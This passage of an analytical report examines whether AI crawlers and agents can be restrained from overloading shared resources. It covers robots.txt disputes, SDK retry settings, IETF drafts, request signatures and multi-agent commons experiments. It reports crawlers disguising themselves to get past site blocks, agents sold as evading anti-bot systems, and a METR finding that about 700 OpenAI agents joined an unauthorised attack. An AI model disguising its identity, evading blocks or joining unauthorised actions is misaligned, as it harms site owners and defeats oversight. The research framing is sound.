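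If the BrowserBase traffic wasn't Perplexity's, Cloudflare had misidentified the crawler. Perplexity's argument about user requests concerns whether robots.txt applies at all, and it would not justify changing names to get past a block. The 2026 chatbot study traced Perplexity's answers only to its declared crawler and Google's, not to any disguised browser, though this can't establish what happened the previous summer. In the second week of the robots.txt ban, Perplexity was no longer returning content from the banned sites.

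Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disputed traffic. The month before, it had started blocking AI crawlers by default and letting sites ask AI companies for payment. This gave Cloudflare a commercial interest in the accusation, but it also sees far more crawler traffic than an academic team can.

### Who bears the load?

A crawler that overloads a website is barely affected, while the site pays for the extra servers and bandwidth. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, reports that AI bots account for roughly 35% of its page views but over 65% of its most expensive requests, according to Chen and colleagues. If the two figures cover the same traffic, a page view by an AI bot is about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as any other page view.

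The difference arises because people mostly request popular pages, while AI crawlers favor rarely read ones. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in regional data centres, where they cost little to serve, but its main data centres have to supply the rarely read ones. In a laboratory test that Chen and colleagues cite, the share of requests that missed the stored copies doubled when AI traffic reached a quarter of the total.

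Commercial sites have reported sudden bursts of crawler traffic. According to *Obituary*, an opinion piece on heise online, Anthropic's crawlers visited the repair site iFixit one million times in 24 hours and Freelancer.com nearly four million times in four hours, an average of about 280 requests a second. Robots.txt offers little protection against such bursts because the standard covers where a crawler may go but not how fast.

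Search engines also imposed a load, but they sent readers back. According to Cloudflare figures cited in the heise article, Anthropic crawled 73,000 pages for each visitor it referred. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found, as *terms.txt* reports, that they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Still, site owners have less reason to put up with crawlers that send them so few readers.

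### Enforcement arrives

Site owners can block a crawler instead of asking it to stay away. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found strong demand for such control in a study of 203 professional artists, many of whom didn't know about robots.txt or couldn't edit the file on their own site. In the researchers' tests, blocking by the companies that relay a site's traffic protected it better than robots.txt did, though few sites used it at the time. About 30% of the popular sites in the ScrapeBench collection had protection that blocked the researchers' program, even from reading the terms of service.

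Crawlers that give their real name are the easiest to block, which gives operators of disguised crawlers a reason to keep disguising them. A site can block Claude-User with one line of configuration. xAI's fetcher is much harder to stop, because it looks like a browser and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. In a check of 100 of those requests, only 38 came from hosting companies, so a site that blocked data centres would still have let most of them in.

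Some open-source projects and other small sites use a proof-of-work page, such as the one that the program Anubis provides, which makes the visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before the site sends the page. If the puzzle takes one second, a reader solves it once and hardly notices. A crawler that fetches a million pages under a new identity each time uses about 280 hours of processor time, which might cost its owner about ten dollars. The puzzle can still stop a crawler because it usually requires running a script, and none of the three companies' fetchers in Chen and colleagues' tests ran scripts. It would stop Anthropic's fetcher too, even though that one reads robots.txt.

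Cryptographic signatures address false names. Under Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, a bot signs its requests with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key. An impostor that copies a crawler's name can't produce its signature. This lets a site treat each known bot differently, but a crawler disguised as a human visitor can leave its requests unsigned.

Sites can charge crawlers only if they can identify and block them, since a crawler that can get the page free has no reason to pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reuse a page fetched for one customer to answer others, OpenAI for about half an hour and the other two for a day or more. That reduces the load on the site, but a publisher that charges per fetch collects one fee for many answers.

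So far, enforcement has added to trust more than it has replaced it. Most sites still publish a robots.txt file, and most blocking relies on names that crawlers choose to give. But an owner who is determined to keep AI crawlers out can no longer count on the file. Congestion control has changed less, since most senders still slow down without a router checking them.

### Why did the two rules fare differently?

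Both rules had a small number of powerful operators. A few vendors supplied most of the world's TCP, and *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists major AI crawlers that belong to companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. But every program that runs on an operating system automatically inherits the vendor's congestion restraint, and a programmer has to work to remove it. A crawler, by contrast, ignores robots.txt unless its author writes code to read it, and a newcomer can build a crawler without using anything that a large vendor supplies.

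Norms and reputation don't separate the two cases as clearly. The IETF published both rules but couldn't enforce either. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, is weaker because it makes a request where the TCP standard uses "MUST NOT", and because it doesn't settle how to treat user-directed fetches. But cheating on robots.txt is easier to detect, because a site owner can find a forbidden visit in the site's log, whereas a household can't tell which sender is crowding its line. The names of the main crawlers are also public. Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of evading robots.txt, and Perplexity defended its conduct. Reputation can't restrain a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser if nobody can identify its operator.

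Crawler operators have less to lose than TCP senders from ignoring the rules, and more to gain. An aggressive upload can ruin the sender's own phone calls, but an aggressive crawler harms someone else's website. If the site fails, the crawler's operator loses one source among millions, and if the site recognises the crawler, it may block it. A sender that follows TCP's congestion rules still delivers its whole file, and cheating saves only a round trip or two on a typical web page. A crawler that obeys a ban gets nothing from the site, which can leave a company unable to answer a customer's question.

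These two differences probably account for most of the contrast. They also fit the history, since search engines obeyed robots.txt while they lost little by it, and compliance became less consistent after site owners began to block crawlers from valuable text. TCP-friendliness eroded in a similar way, on the long, fast paths where it slowed senders the most. Incentives don't explain everything, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers, yet only Anthropic's fetcher reads the file.

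One comparison can't prove that what crawlers stood to lose or gain was decisive. New companies, new uses for web text and a wave of new bans all arrived within a few years, and any of them could have weakened the custom. The 40-day experiment came closest to separating these causes, because it changed the strictness of the rules while the bots stayed the same. The bots complied less as obeying meant giving up more. But the experiment covered only visitors to a single institution.

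## Could vendor defaults, standards and reputation restrain AI agents?

Every program inherits congestion control from the operating system, but crawlers had no equivalent source of restraint. AI agents might have one, because many of them run on models and programming tools from a few companies. If those companies build in restraint, most people who use agents may never remove it. They could also follow standards for agent traffic, and they have reputations to protect. But defaults, standards and reputation are all weaker restraints on agents than they were on TCP senders.

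### How few vendors are there?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers ran their own models. That is about as concentrated as the operating system market was when a few vendors supplied most of the world's TCP. Switching is easier for agents, though, since nine of the 30, mostly business tools, let customers choose among model providers.

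The index included only products that people could use without programming and that had either heavy public interest or a large or prominent developer. Staufer and colleagues left out the frameworks that programmers use to build their own agents, so the count is weak evidence about home-made agents, whose builders have the freest choice of model.

Some of those builders use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own hardware and retrain. The maker can't update or withdraw the copies. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual models can lag further. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5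 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists longer lags for particular skills, such as six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

An agent doesn't need the newest model to overload a website. In an industry newsletter article, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two recent open-weight models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. Anyone who dislikes a closed model's restraint can therefore get similar abilities from an open model several months later, and retrain it if it is restrained too. Removing congestion control from TCP, by contrast, required someone who could write kernel code. But most users of open-weight models probably won't retrain them, so the makers' choices still matter.

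### Where the back-off settings are

The closest counterpart to the kernel's congestion control is the software development kit (SDK), a library that developers' programs use to call a company's AI service. When the service is overloaded or the customer has sent too many requests, the service returns an error. The SDK then waits and tries again, typically doubling the wait after each failure (exponential back-off). It also varies the waits at random (jitter). *Retries and Resilience*, documentation from the database company Pinecone, explains that without jitter, many clients with the same settings would retry at the same moment.

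The table shows some default settings. Google's come from Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*, those for the agent framework Strands from the Strands Agents documentation, and OpenAI's from documentation on Mintlify. Anthropic's number of retries comes from an unofficial guide, Claude API Cookbook's *Claude API Error Handling, Rate Limits & Retry Logic*, and its wait times from source code that Supermodel Tools reproduces. The companies may have changed some of these values since.

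| Software | Retries after a failed request | Wait before each retry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python SDK | 2 | exponential, with jitter |
| Anthropic's Python SDK | 2 | what the server asks for, up to 60 seconds; otherwise exponential, with jitter |
| Google's Gen AI Python SDK | 4 | about 1 second at first, at most 60 |
| Strands Agents, TypeScript version | 5 | 4 seconds at first, then doubling, at most 240 |

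Ignoring jitter, the five waits in Strands are 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 seconds, so the agent gives up after about two minutes of waiting.

These settings delay repeated requests but don't slow down new ones. Suppose a program sends 100 new requests a second to a service that is rejecting half of everything it receives. With two retries allowed, 50 of those requests come back for a second attempt and 25 for a third, so the overloaded service receives 175 requests a second. The back-off spaces out the extra 75 but doesn't remove them. A TCP sender in the same position would shrink its window and send less. Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If a framework makes six attempts, and each goes through an SDK that makes three, one request can turn into 18.

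Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers something closer to congestion control. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, its SDKs have an adaptive mode that can hold back first requests as well as retries. But the default, standard mode delays only retries, and AWS recommends the adaptive mode only for programs that call a single resource, often hit its limits and can tolerate delay. Both modes have a quota on retries. Pinecone's library also has a retry budget, and it sends fewer requests at once when the service throttles it.

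A larger weakness is that each company's SDK covers only calls to that company's own service. When an agent opens a web page or uses somebody else's service, the request usually goes through a browser, another library or code the agent has written. OpenAI's Ruby SDK follows the Retry-After header, according to Mintlify, and OpenAI's server can also control whether the SDK retries. But in the fetcher tests described in the last section, OpenAI's web fetcher retried a request to an outside website before the ten-second wait specified by the site was over.

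The companies don't rely on the defaults even for their own services. Anthropic's server returns one error when its machines are full and another when a customer has used up its quota, and the quota applies whatever the customer's software does. A developer who removed the delays from the SDK would therefore gain little. A small website without quotas lacks this protection.

Changing the retry settings takes about one line of code and no administrator rights. A developer can raise the number of retries in Anthropic's SDK or set it to zero, adjust Google's retry behaviour, or choose AWS's retry mode, and an agent may be able to do the same. Staufer and colleagues included only agents that could make changes on a computer and choose their own tools, and such agents can often write a short script that bypasses the SDK. Language models have already rewritten Linux's congestion control, and a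 loop that retries without waiting is much easier to write. There seems to be no published measurement of how often code written by agents includes a delay between retries.

The vendor condition is therefore only partly met. Many agents have restrained defaults, but these mainly protect the vendors' own servers, and a developer or an agent can remove them.

### What a shared vendor spreads

When many agents use the same closed model, the company that runs it on its own servers can correct them all at once, without anyone installing anything. Paxson's corrections to TCP in the 1990s helped only the machines whose owners installed the patch. Staufer and colleagues add that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models, but warn that an outage, a price change or a safety lapse at one company could affect every product that depends on it.

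A small flaw in Anthropic's SDK could make agents act in step. The SDK adds random variation (jitter) to its own waits, but when a server specifies a wait of up to 60 seconds, it waits exactly that long. If an overloaded server tells 1,000 agents at once to wait ten seconds, they return almost together, and the server may have to turn most of them away again. The server could avoid this by giving each agent a different wait. The SDK also ignores any request to wait longer than 60 seconds and uses its own schedule instead, so agents may return too early to a server that needs two minutes to recover.

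Agents can also misbehave together for reasons unrelated to retry settings. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one unauthorised attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The other 500 or so didn't join, so agents from the same vendor don't always behave alike.

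### What the standards bodies have published

The IETF's documents on TCP limit how aggressively a sender may transmit. No adopted IETF standard does this for AI agents, so the standards condition is mostly unmet so far.

The adopted standards that bear on AI agents cover web traffic in general. RFC 6585 (2012) defines the "too many requests" error and RFC 9110 (2022) defines the Retry-After header, but neither obliges a client to slow down. RFC 9421 (2024) sets out a way to sign web requests. The robots.txt standard is also relevant.

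Most of the newer work on agents and AI crawlers was still in draft in autumn 2026. An Internet-Draft is a working document that lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. Several deal with conduct:

- Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose headers in which a server announces its quota, so that a client can slow down before it receives an error. Pardue, in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, thought the design of the previous version seemed sound but marked it "Not Ready", mainly because of an accumulation of small problems.
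- Illyes, Kühlewind and Kohn (2026), in *Crawler best practices*, set out good conduct for crawlers. They wrote it as individuals, without a working group's backing, and the draft expired on 11 October 2026.
- Keller and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Vocabulary*, are drafting terms in which publishers could state how AI models may use their content. Their August version still carries a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS".

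The IETF's work on AI crawler preferences shows how hard agreement has been. The IETF set up the group in January 2025 and expected specifications by that September. When the group asked for final comments, several participants raised fundamental objections, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). By March 2026, according to an IETF meeting summary, the chairs were cutting contentious terms to find a core that everyone could accept. Even a finished standard would be voluntary, because the group is not creating technical enforcement.

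Standards for communication between agents are at an earlier stage. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a January blog post, was still about identifying which standards are needed. In March the IETF held a meeting to coordinate efforts, including some at other bodies. Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* lists the W3C, which writes web standards, the mobile-network body 3GPP and the Linux Foundation. In July a session in Vienna discussed forming a working group. Hayes, in the trade-press article *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, reports that the IETF had chartered the group but that participants rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. The draft minutes, IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), are a better guide to the group's status, and they record only non-binding shows of hands that still needed confirmation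 on a mailing list.

Developers have adopted protocols from outside the IETF. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index support the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and six support Agent-to-Agent, which lets agents exchange messages. CUBIC and BBR also spread before the IETF had published anything about them. But connecting an agent to more tools makes it more useful, while a speed limit restricts it, so the adoption of tool protocols doesn't show that speed limits would spread as easily.

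Restraint may not require a finished standard. Jacobson's code was slowing senders down more than a decade before Floyd set out the norm in RFC 2914. But by then the IETF was describing software that most computers already ran, and the published evidence on AI agents shows no comparable default for their visits to other people's websites.

### Can a website trace an agent to its operator?

Reputation can restrain only the agents that a website can trace, and those appear to be a minority of the 30 in the index. Seven publish a stable name for their requests and the network addresses they use, so a site can check one against the other. Six imitate an ordinary Chrome browser and use home or local network addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. For 21 of the agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. They worked from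 public documents and didn't test the agents' behaviour, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments.

Some developers present concealment as a feature. Browser Use advertises an agent that gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human", so its customers may welcome conduct that website owners resent. Disguise doesn't always work. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself, which suggests that Amazon could tell whose agent it was, although a small site would find that harder.

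*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a standard for the kind of signed requests that Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth uses. An agent's operator publishes its public key at a web address, and the agent includes that address in every request. After checking the signature, a website can use the address as the agent's name and count, limit or block requests under that name.

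The operator can replace its keys without losing the name. Each signature has an expiry time, so a thief who copies a signed request can reuse it only until then.

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and an IETF working group has adopted their document as a draft. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the group planned to send its authentication standard for approval in April 2026. The draft of 1 September had not yet been sent for approval.

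Signatures stop impostors, but they would do less to hold operators accountable for their agents. Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It proves only that the sender holds a key published at a particular address. An operator whose address gets a bad reputation can switch to a new one, much as Nagle's malicious computer could send packets from many false addresses. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the method for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. Websites can't identify evaders by a missing signature either, since most web requests are unsigned.

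The method also has practical weaknesses. An operator whose secret key leaks can remove the matching public key from the web address where it publishes the key, but websites that have stored a copy may accept the stolen key until they refresh that copy. If the address goes offline, websites whose copies expire during the outage can no longer verify any agent that relies on it. A single outage at a vendor that signs for millions of agents could therefore make all of them unrecognisable.

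Privacy limits how precisely a signature can identify who is behind an agent. A key that belonged to one person would let websites track that person, so Meunier and Major suggest that a key should represent a company, a role or an automated service. A signature from ChatGPT Agent, for example, identifies OpenAI and not the customer. If one customer's agent floods a website, the owner can block ChatGPT Agent, but this also shuts out every other customer. Such blocks would give OpenAI a reason to control its customers' agents, but they would put no direct pressure on the customer, who could move to another vendor or to an open-weight model.

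*Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an individual IETF draft from May, describes a public card for each agent that would state its identity, purpose, keys and "rate expectations". The rate expectations are closer than the signatures to TCP's rules on how fast to send. But the operator writes the card, so websites would still have to check it against the traffic they receive.

Someone would also have to record how each named agent behaves. The IETF put "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots" outside the group's remit, along with identifying the agent's user and detecting bots that choose not to take part. It also excluded machine-only services and interfaces between agents, where much agent traffic may end up. Companies that sell protection to many websites are the obvious candidates to keep these records. Cloudflare already decides which bots count as verified, and Meunier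 and Major's method lets a website leave signature checking to such a company.

A few such companies could then decide which agents may use much of the web. An early version of the group's charter, *DRAFT Charter*, warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of automated clients, and the approved charter asks the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". The danger grows as names become more valuable. An operator has a reason to protect its agent's name only if websites treat unknown agents worse than those with a good record. That treatment puts a new developer with an honest agent at a disadvantage, but without it an agent with a bad record loses nothing by changing its name. Meunier and Major leave the choice to each website, and their draft neither requires websites to treat unsigned requests differently nor gives grounds for doing so.

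## Do AI agents have reasons to hold back from a shared resource?

If agents did better for themselves by holding back, websites would depend less on agents' names and default settings. TCP senders sometimes benefit from holding back, because an aggressive upload delays its owner's phone calls and many transfers gain almost nothing from extra speed. Whether an agent benefits depends on who pays for its extra requests, what it gains from them and whether it can detect the harm. The answers differ between a metered service, a public website, a booking system and a company's computing cluster.

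### Who pays for an extra request?

Both reasons for restraint apply when, for example, a paid data service allows each account 60 requests a minute. An agent that sends 600 in a minute gets 60 answers and 540 errors. It gains nothing from the extra requests and sees the errors immediately. Other customers notice little because the limit protects them, much as a provider's cap on one household protects the neighbours.

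Agents that share one account have weaker reasons to hold back. Suppose a company runs 20 agents on a quota of 60 requests a minute, and each needs three. Together they use the whole quota. If one agent sends 30 instead, and the service accepts requests in proportion to how many each agent sends, that agent gets about 21 accepted and the others get about two each. The company pays the bill, which an agent doesn't see unless its software shows it.

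A limit per account also doesn't protect a service when its customers' total demand exceeds its capacity. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical service that many AI assistants share on behalf of different users. If too many of them use it heavily, it slows down for everyone. The assistants can't identify one another or agree on how much each should use.

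On a public website with no request limits, the owner bears the burden of heavy use. Suppose an agent needs 200 pages to compare prices, and each page takes half a second to load. Fetching them one at a time takes 100 seconds, and fetching 20 at once takes five. This saves far more time than a TCP sender saves by cheating on a web page, and retry delays don't reduce the saving. If the site can serve 50 requests at once, three such agents overload it. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers that accidentally took down some small code-hosting sites while competing to collect training data.

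An agent can detect slow pages and errors, but these look much the same whether it caused the overload or arrived during it. If the site fails after the agent has fetched its 200 pages, the agent never finds out.

A booking system gives the strongest incentive to send more requests. Suppose 1,000 people want ten places at an event, and the organiser draws ten requests at random. If everyone sends one request, each person has a 1% chance. If one user's agent sends ten, there are 1,009 requests in total and that user's chance rises to about 9.5%. If everyone's agent sends ten, each person's chance is back to 1%, and the organiser has 10,000 requests to handle instead of 1,000. A user who then went back to one request would have a chance of about 0.1%. The ten TCP senders in the example face the same problem.

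Some booking systems give a cancelled place to whoever asks first. An agent that checks every second will get nearly all of these places ahead of people who check every ten minutes, and the operator has to handle 600 of its checks for each one of theirs. Other systems take entries, and the organiser can limit each person to one only if it can tell people apart. In both kinds of system, the agent learns only whether it got a place, not who missed out.

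A company with its own computing cluster pays for the machines and also bears the delays. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models such a cluster with five agents, which handle images, text, video, code and voice on one server with 20 units of computing power. Each agent gets what it requests unless the total exceeds 20 units, in which case the server throttles them. When four agents ask for three units each, the fifth can ask for eight and get it. If all five ask for eight, the requests total 40 and everyone's work slows down.

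An agent in a cluster has a better chance of noticing the harm than one on the open web, because it often uses the same queue again the next day. The company running the cluster can also see every request and install a scheduler that decides what each agent gets, as Google does on its private network.

So an agent that sends too much reliably harms itself only when a limit applies to it alone. In the cluster, the harm falls on the group of agents that caused it. Several experiments put language models in this situation, where each has a selfish reason to hold back as long as enough others do too.

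### The fishing experiment of 2024

The best-known simulation is GovSim, in which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models of the time. Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons remain, the fish stock collapses for good. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the fish with pasture for sheep or clean water for factories.

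Five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish, and the fish they leave double each month. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the catch is sustainable and gives each of them 120 tons over a year. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third. Groups that emptied the lake in the first month got 20 tons per agent, a sixth of the sustainable yearly catch.

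Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions and counted the runs in which the resource lasted 12 months.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival, in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0–1.8 |

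Removing discussion raised overuse by 22% among the four most successful models. Agents that could talk usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one, but they were worse at defending it. When a fifth agent, instructed to maximise its own profit, joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

The researchers also tried adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Average survival time rose by four months. But the sentence gave agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have had to calculate, as well as reminding them of the others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 study with a similar result, in which agents equipped to consider future consequences sustained a shared pool better than short-sighted ones.

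These models are at least two years old, so the survival rates are out of date. The design is still useful because it separates an agent's need to work out the limit from its need to expect the others to respect it.

### Newer models and an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 without the discussion. In each run, four copies of the same model each manage a household that has spare solar power by day and needs 10 kWh at night. They can store power in their own batteries, give some to a shared reserve, cut their use, or draw on the reserve. Like the fish, the reserve renews itself fastest when it is half full. The instructions tell each agent to keep its own electricity running and warn that heavy use of the reserve can reduce what the whole group has later, but they do not ask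 it to cooperate. The agents can't see what the others took and don't know that the run ends after 24 rounds.

The four households together need 11 kWh a round from the reserve. When the reserve could renew at 11 kWh or more, all three models kept it healthy. When the researchers cut the maximum renewal to 9.2 kWh, 29 of 30 runs emptied it, on average between round 14 and round 20. The households had to buy the shortfall from the grid, and more than 90% of it fell in the second half of the run. To avoid the shortfall, each household needed to use about 0.46 kWh less per round, under 5% of its night-time demand.

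Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a purely selfish player would have preserved the reserve if it valued each round at 95% of the one before, the same kind of discounting as in the repeated games described earlier. The models' results resembled those of a selfish player that valued each round at 90 to 92% of the one before. The researchers don't claim that the models discount the future this way, since poor planning or a failure to understand how the reserve renews could produce the same results.

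The experiment directly tests the self-harm explanation. The agents that overused the reserve did so despite a warning, and they were the ones that ran short. BitTorrent's users also kept spoiling their own phone calls for years, until a company changed the software.

### When agents crowd the same server

A reserve runs down over time, whereas a busy server or website recovers as soon as the requests stop. But agents may overload it by all arriving together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of 16 agents one job to finish on either of two simulated servers. Server A could take six jobs a round and server B two. If more agents chose a server than it could take, it selected among them at random and the rest had to try again.

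In one test, agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups of GPT-6 Luna agents, all 16 agents first went to server A, which served six. The ten it rejected then all went to server B, which was idle and served two, and the remaining eight all went back to A. Without the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again and the jobs finished sooner. The counts made congestion worse because every agent drew the same conclusion from them.

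In the main test, server A had just recovered from an outage. Nine agents still had jobs to do, with one round left. An official status report still listed A as down, but each agent saw a record that A had just served a request. If seven agents had gone to A and two to server B, eight jobs would have finished. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A, so about six jobs finished and B stood idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned towards B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 jobs on average. If all nine agents had chosen at random with the best possible odds, they would have finished 7.4 on average.

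An agent that chose A had a six-in-nine chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed if it had been the only one to choose B. Crowding therefore hurt each agent as well as the group. Telling Haiku that nine agents were competing changed nothing. But giving each agent a different random number, without explanation, raised the average to about 7.4 jobs with Sol and Gemini, which used the numbers to choose different servers, much as jitter spreads out retries. The effect disappeared when all nine agents got the same number, and Sol did worse than with no number at all. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored their numbers, and Opus refused to answer in a third of cases.

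Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had found a similar problem with older models. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to ask for one unit of a resource that had one or two units to give. An agent scored a point for asking when there was room or for holding back when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. Large models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. Agents that decided by a suitably weighted coin toss would have overloaded it in 26 to 31%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the two sets of runs differed in more than model size.

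### Larger groups and fixed strategies

GovSim had five agents, while a popular website may have thousands. Willis and colleagues tested groups of up to 256 players by asking each model for a strategy once, having it turn the strategy into a program, and letting the programs play. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the requests asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for one that served the individual player.

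In one of the three games, each player takes either a full share of a common stock or half a share, for 20 rounds. The stock recovers completely if everyone takes half, but is gone after one round if everyone takes a full share. Groups of Claude or GPT programs written to serve the group did well at every size. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they achieved only about half of the possible welfare, even when every program had instructions to serve the group. When most programs were selfish, Claude's and GPT's results also worsened as the groups grew.

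The researchers then simulated 512 users who copied the choices of more successful users. In groups of four, 56% of users ended up with programs that served the group, and welfare in the stock game was 91% of the possible range. In groups of 64, those figures were 19% and 15%. The damage from a selfish program in a large group is spread across all 64 users, so its owner bears little of it. Christin and colleagues, by contrast, argued that a cheat's gain in TCP would shrink as the number of senders grew.

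### What sanctions did

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the shared resource is a common fund that grows when agents pay into it. Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The fund multiplies the group's contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally among its members, so an agent in a group of seven gets back about 0.23 of each token it puts in. In the group with sanctions, a member can also spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

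The agents differed widely in how much they paid in:

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 |
| People, in an earlier study of the same game | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high, medium and low reasoning effort | 12.6, 11.1 and 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The models at the bottom are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They often chose the group without sanctions, and o1-mini agents contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% of their turns. Models that contributed a lot nearly all joined the group with sanctions, but they rewarded good contributors far more than they punished bad ones, while the people had punished more than they rewarded. Punishment also used up many tokens. Groups of o3-mini at high effort ended with 37 tokens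 per agent per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

An agent on a public website, like a TCP sender, can't tell who is cheating. The experiment, by contrast, gave its agents a full record of what each agent had paid, under names that changed every round. Even if models were good at punishing cheats, few of the four settings would let them.

### Do more capable models hold back more?

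In GovSim, the strongest models of 2024 lasted longest, and a model's score on a test of choosing a sustainable amount predicted survival well. But in the common-fund game, the reasoning models gave less than ordinary ones. One explanation is that a selfish agent loses by emptying the lake but gains by keeping all 20 tokens in the fund game, so a model that calculates better should preserve the lake but keep the tokens.

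The energy experiment doesn't fit this explanation very well. Draining the reserve was also a mistake, but more reasoning effort clearly helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall below the reserve's healthy level fell from 46% to 10%. GPT and Grok did no better with more effort. In the server test, Opus and Sol crowded server A as completely as the smaller Haiku and Luna did, although Sol used the random numbers much better.

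Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that the answer depends on how much there is to share. Seven very small language models competed for between one and six places. When there were places for fewer than about half of the models, groups with varied, adaptable members overloaded the resource more than coin-tossing did. When there were more places, they overloaded it less. The models only forecast demand, and a separate program turned each forecast into a decision, so the result may not carry over to large models that decide for themselves. If it did, that would be concerning, because restraint matters most when places are scarce.

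### How far the experiments reach

Most of these groups had between three and 16 members, and all but a few of the experiments used copies of a single model. A real website receives agents from several vendors at once. Copies of one model may crowd together more than a mixed group would, or they may settle more easily on a common limit.

The rules were also much simpler than the web's. An agent could pick a server, pick an amount, or answer yes or no, but it could not open a second account, write a script, or send ten requests instead of one. The experiments therefore can't show whether agents would flood a booking system, where flooding would benefit them most.

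These experiments differ from ordinary use mainly in their instructions. The GovSim agents knew exactly how the fish multiplied, Mori and Johnson's agents knew how many players and places there were, and the energy agents had a warning. Somebody who asks an agent to book a table doesn't mention the restaurant's web server or the other diners. An agent without this information might show less restraint, although words like "payoff" and "players" in the instructions could have made the agents in the experiments more competitive.

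Agents also decide differently from TCP. A TCP sender runs the same fixed code every time, so one test of the software holds for every copy. An agent told to finish a task may respond to an error by waiting in one run and opening more connections in the next. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated one of their tests without the record of A's success, the share of Luna's requests that went to A ranged from 27% to 52%. The wording of the request had a larger effect in the scraping tests described earlier.

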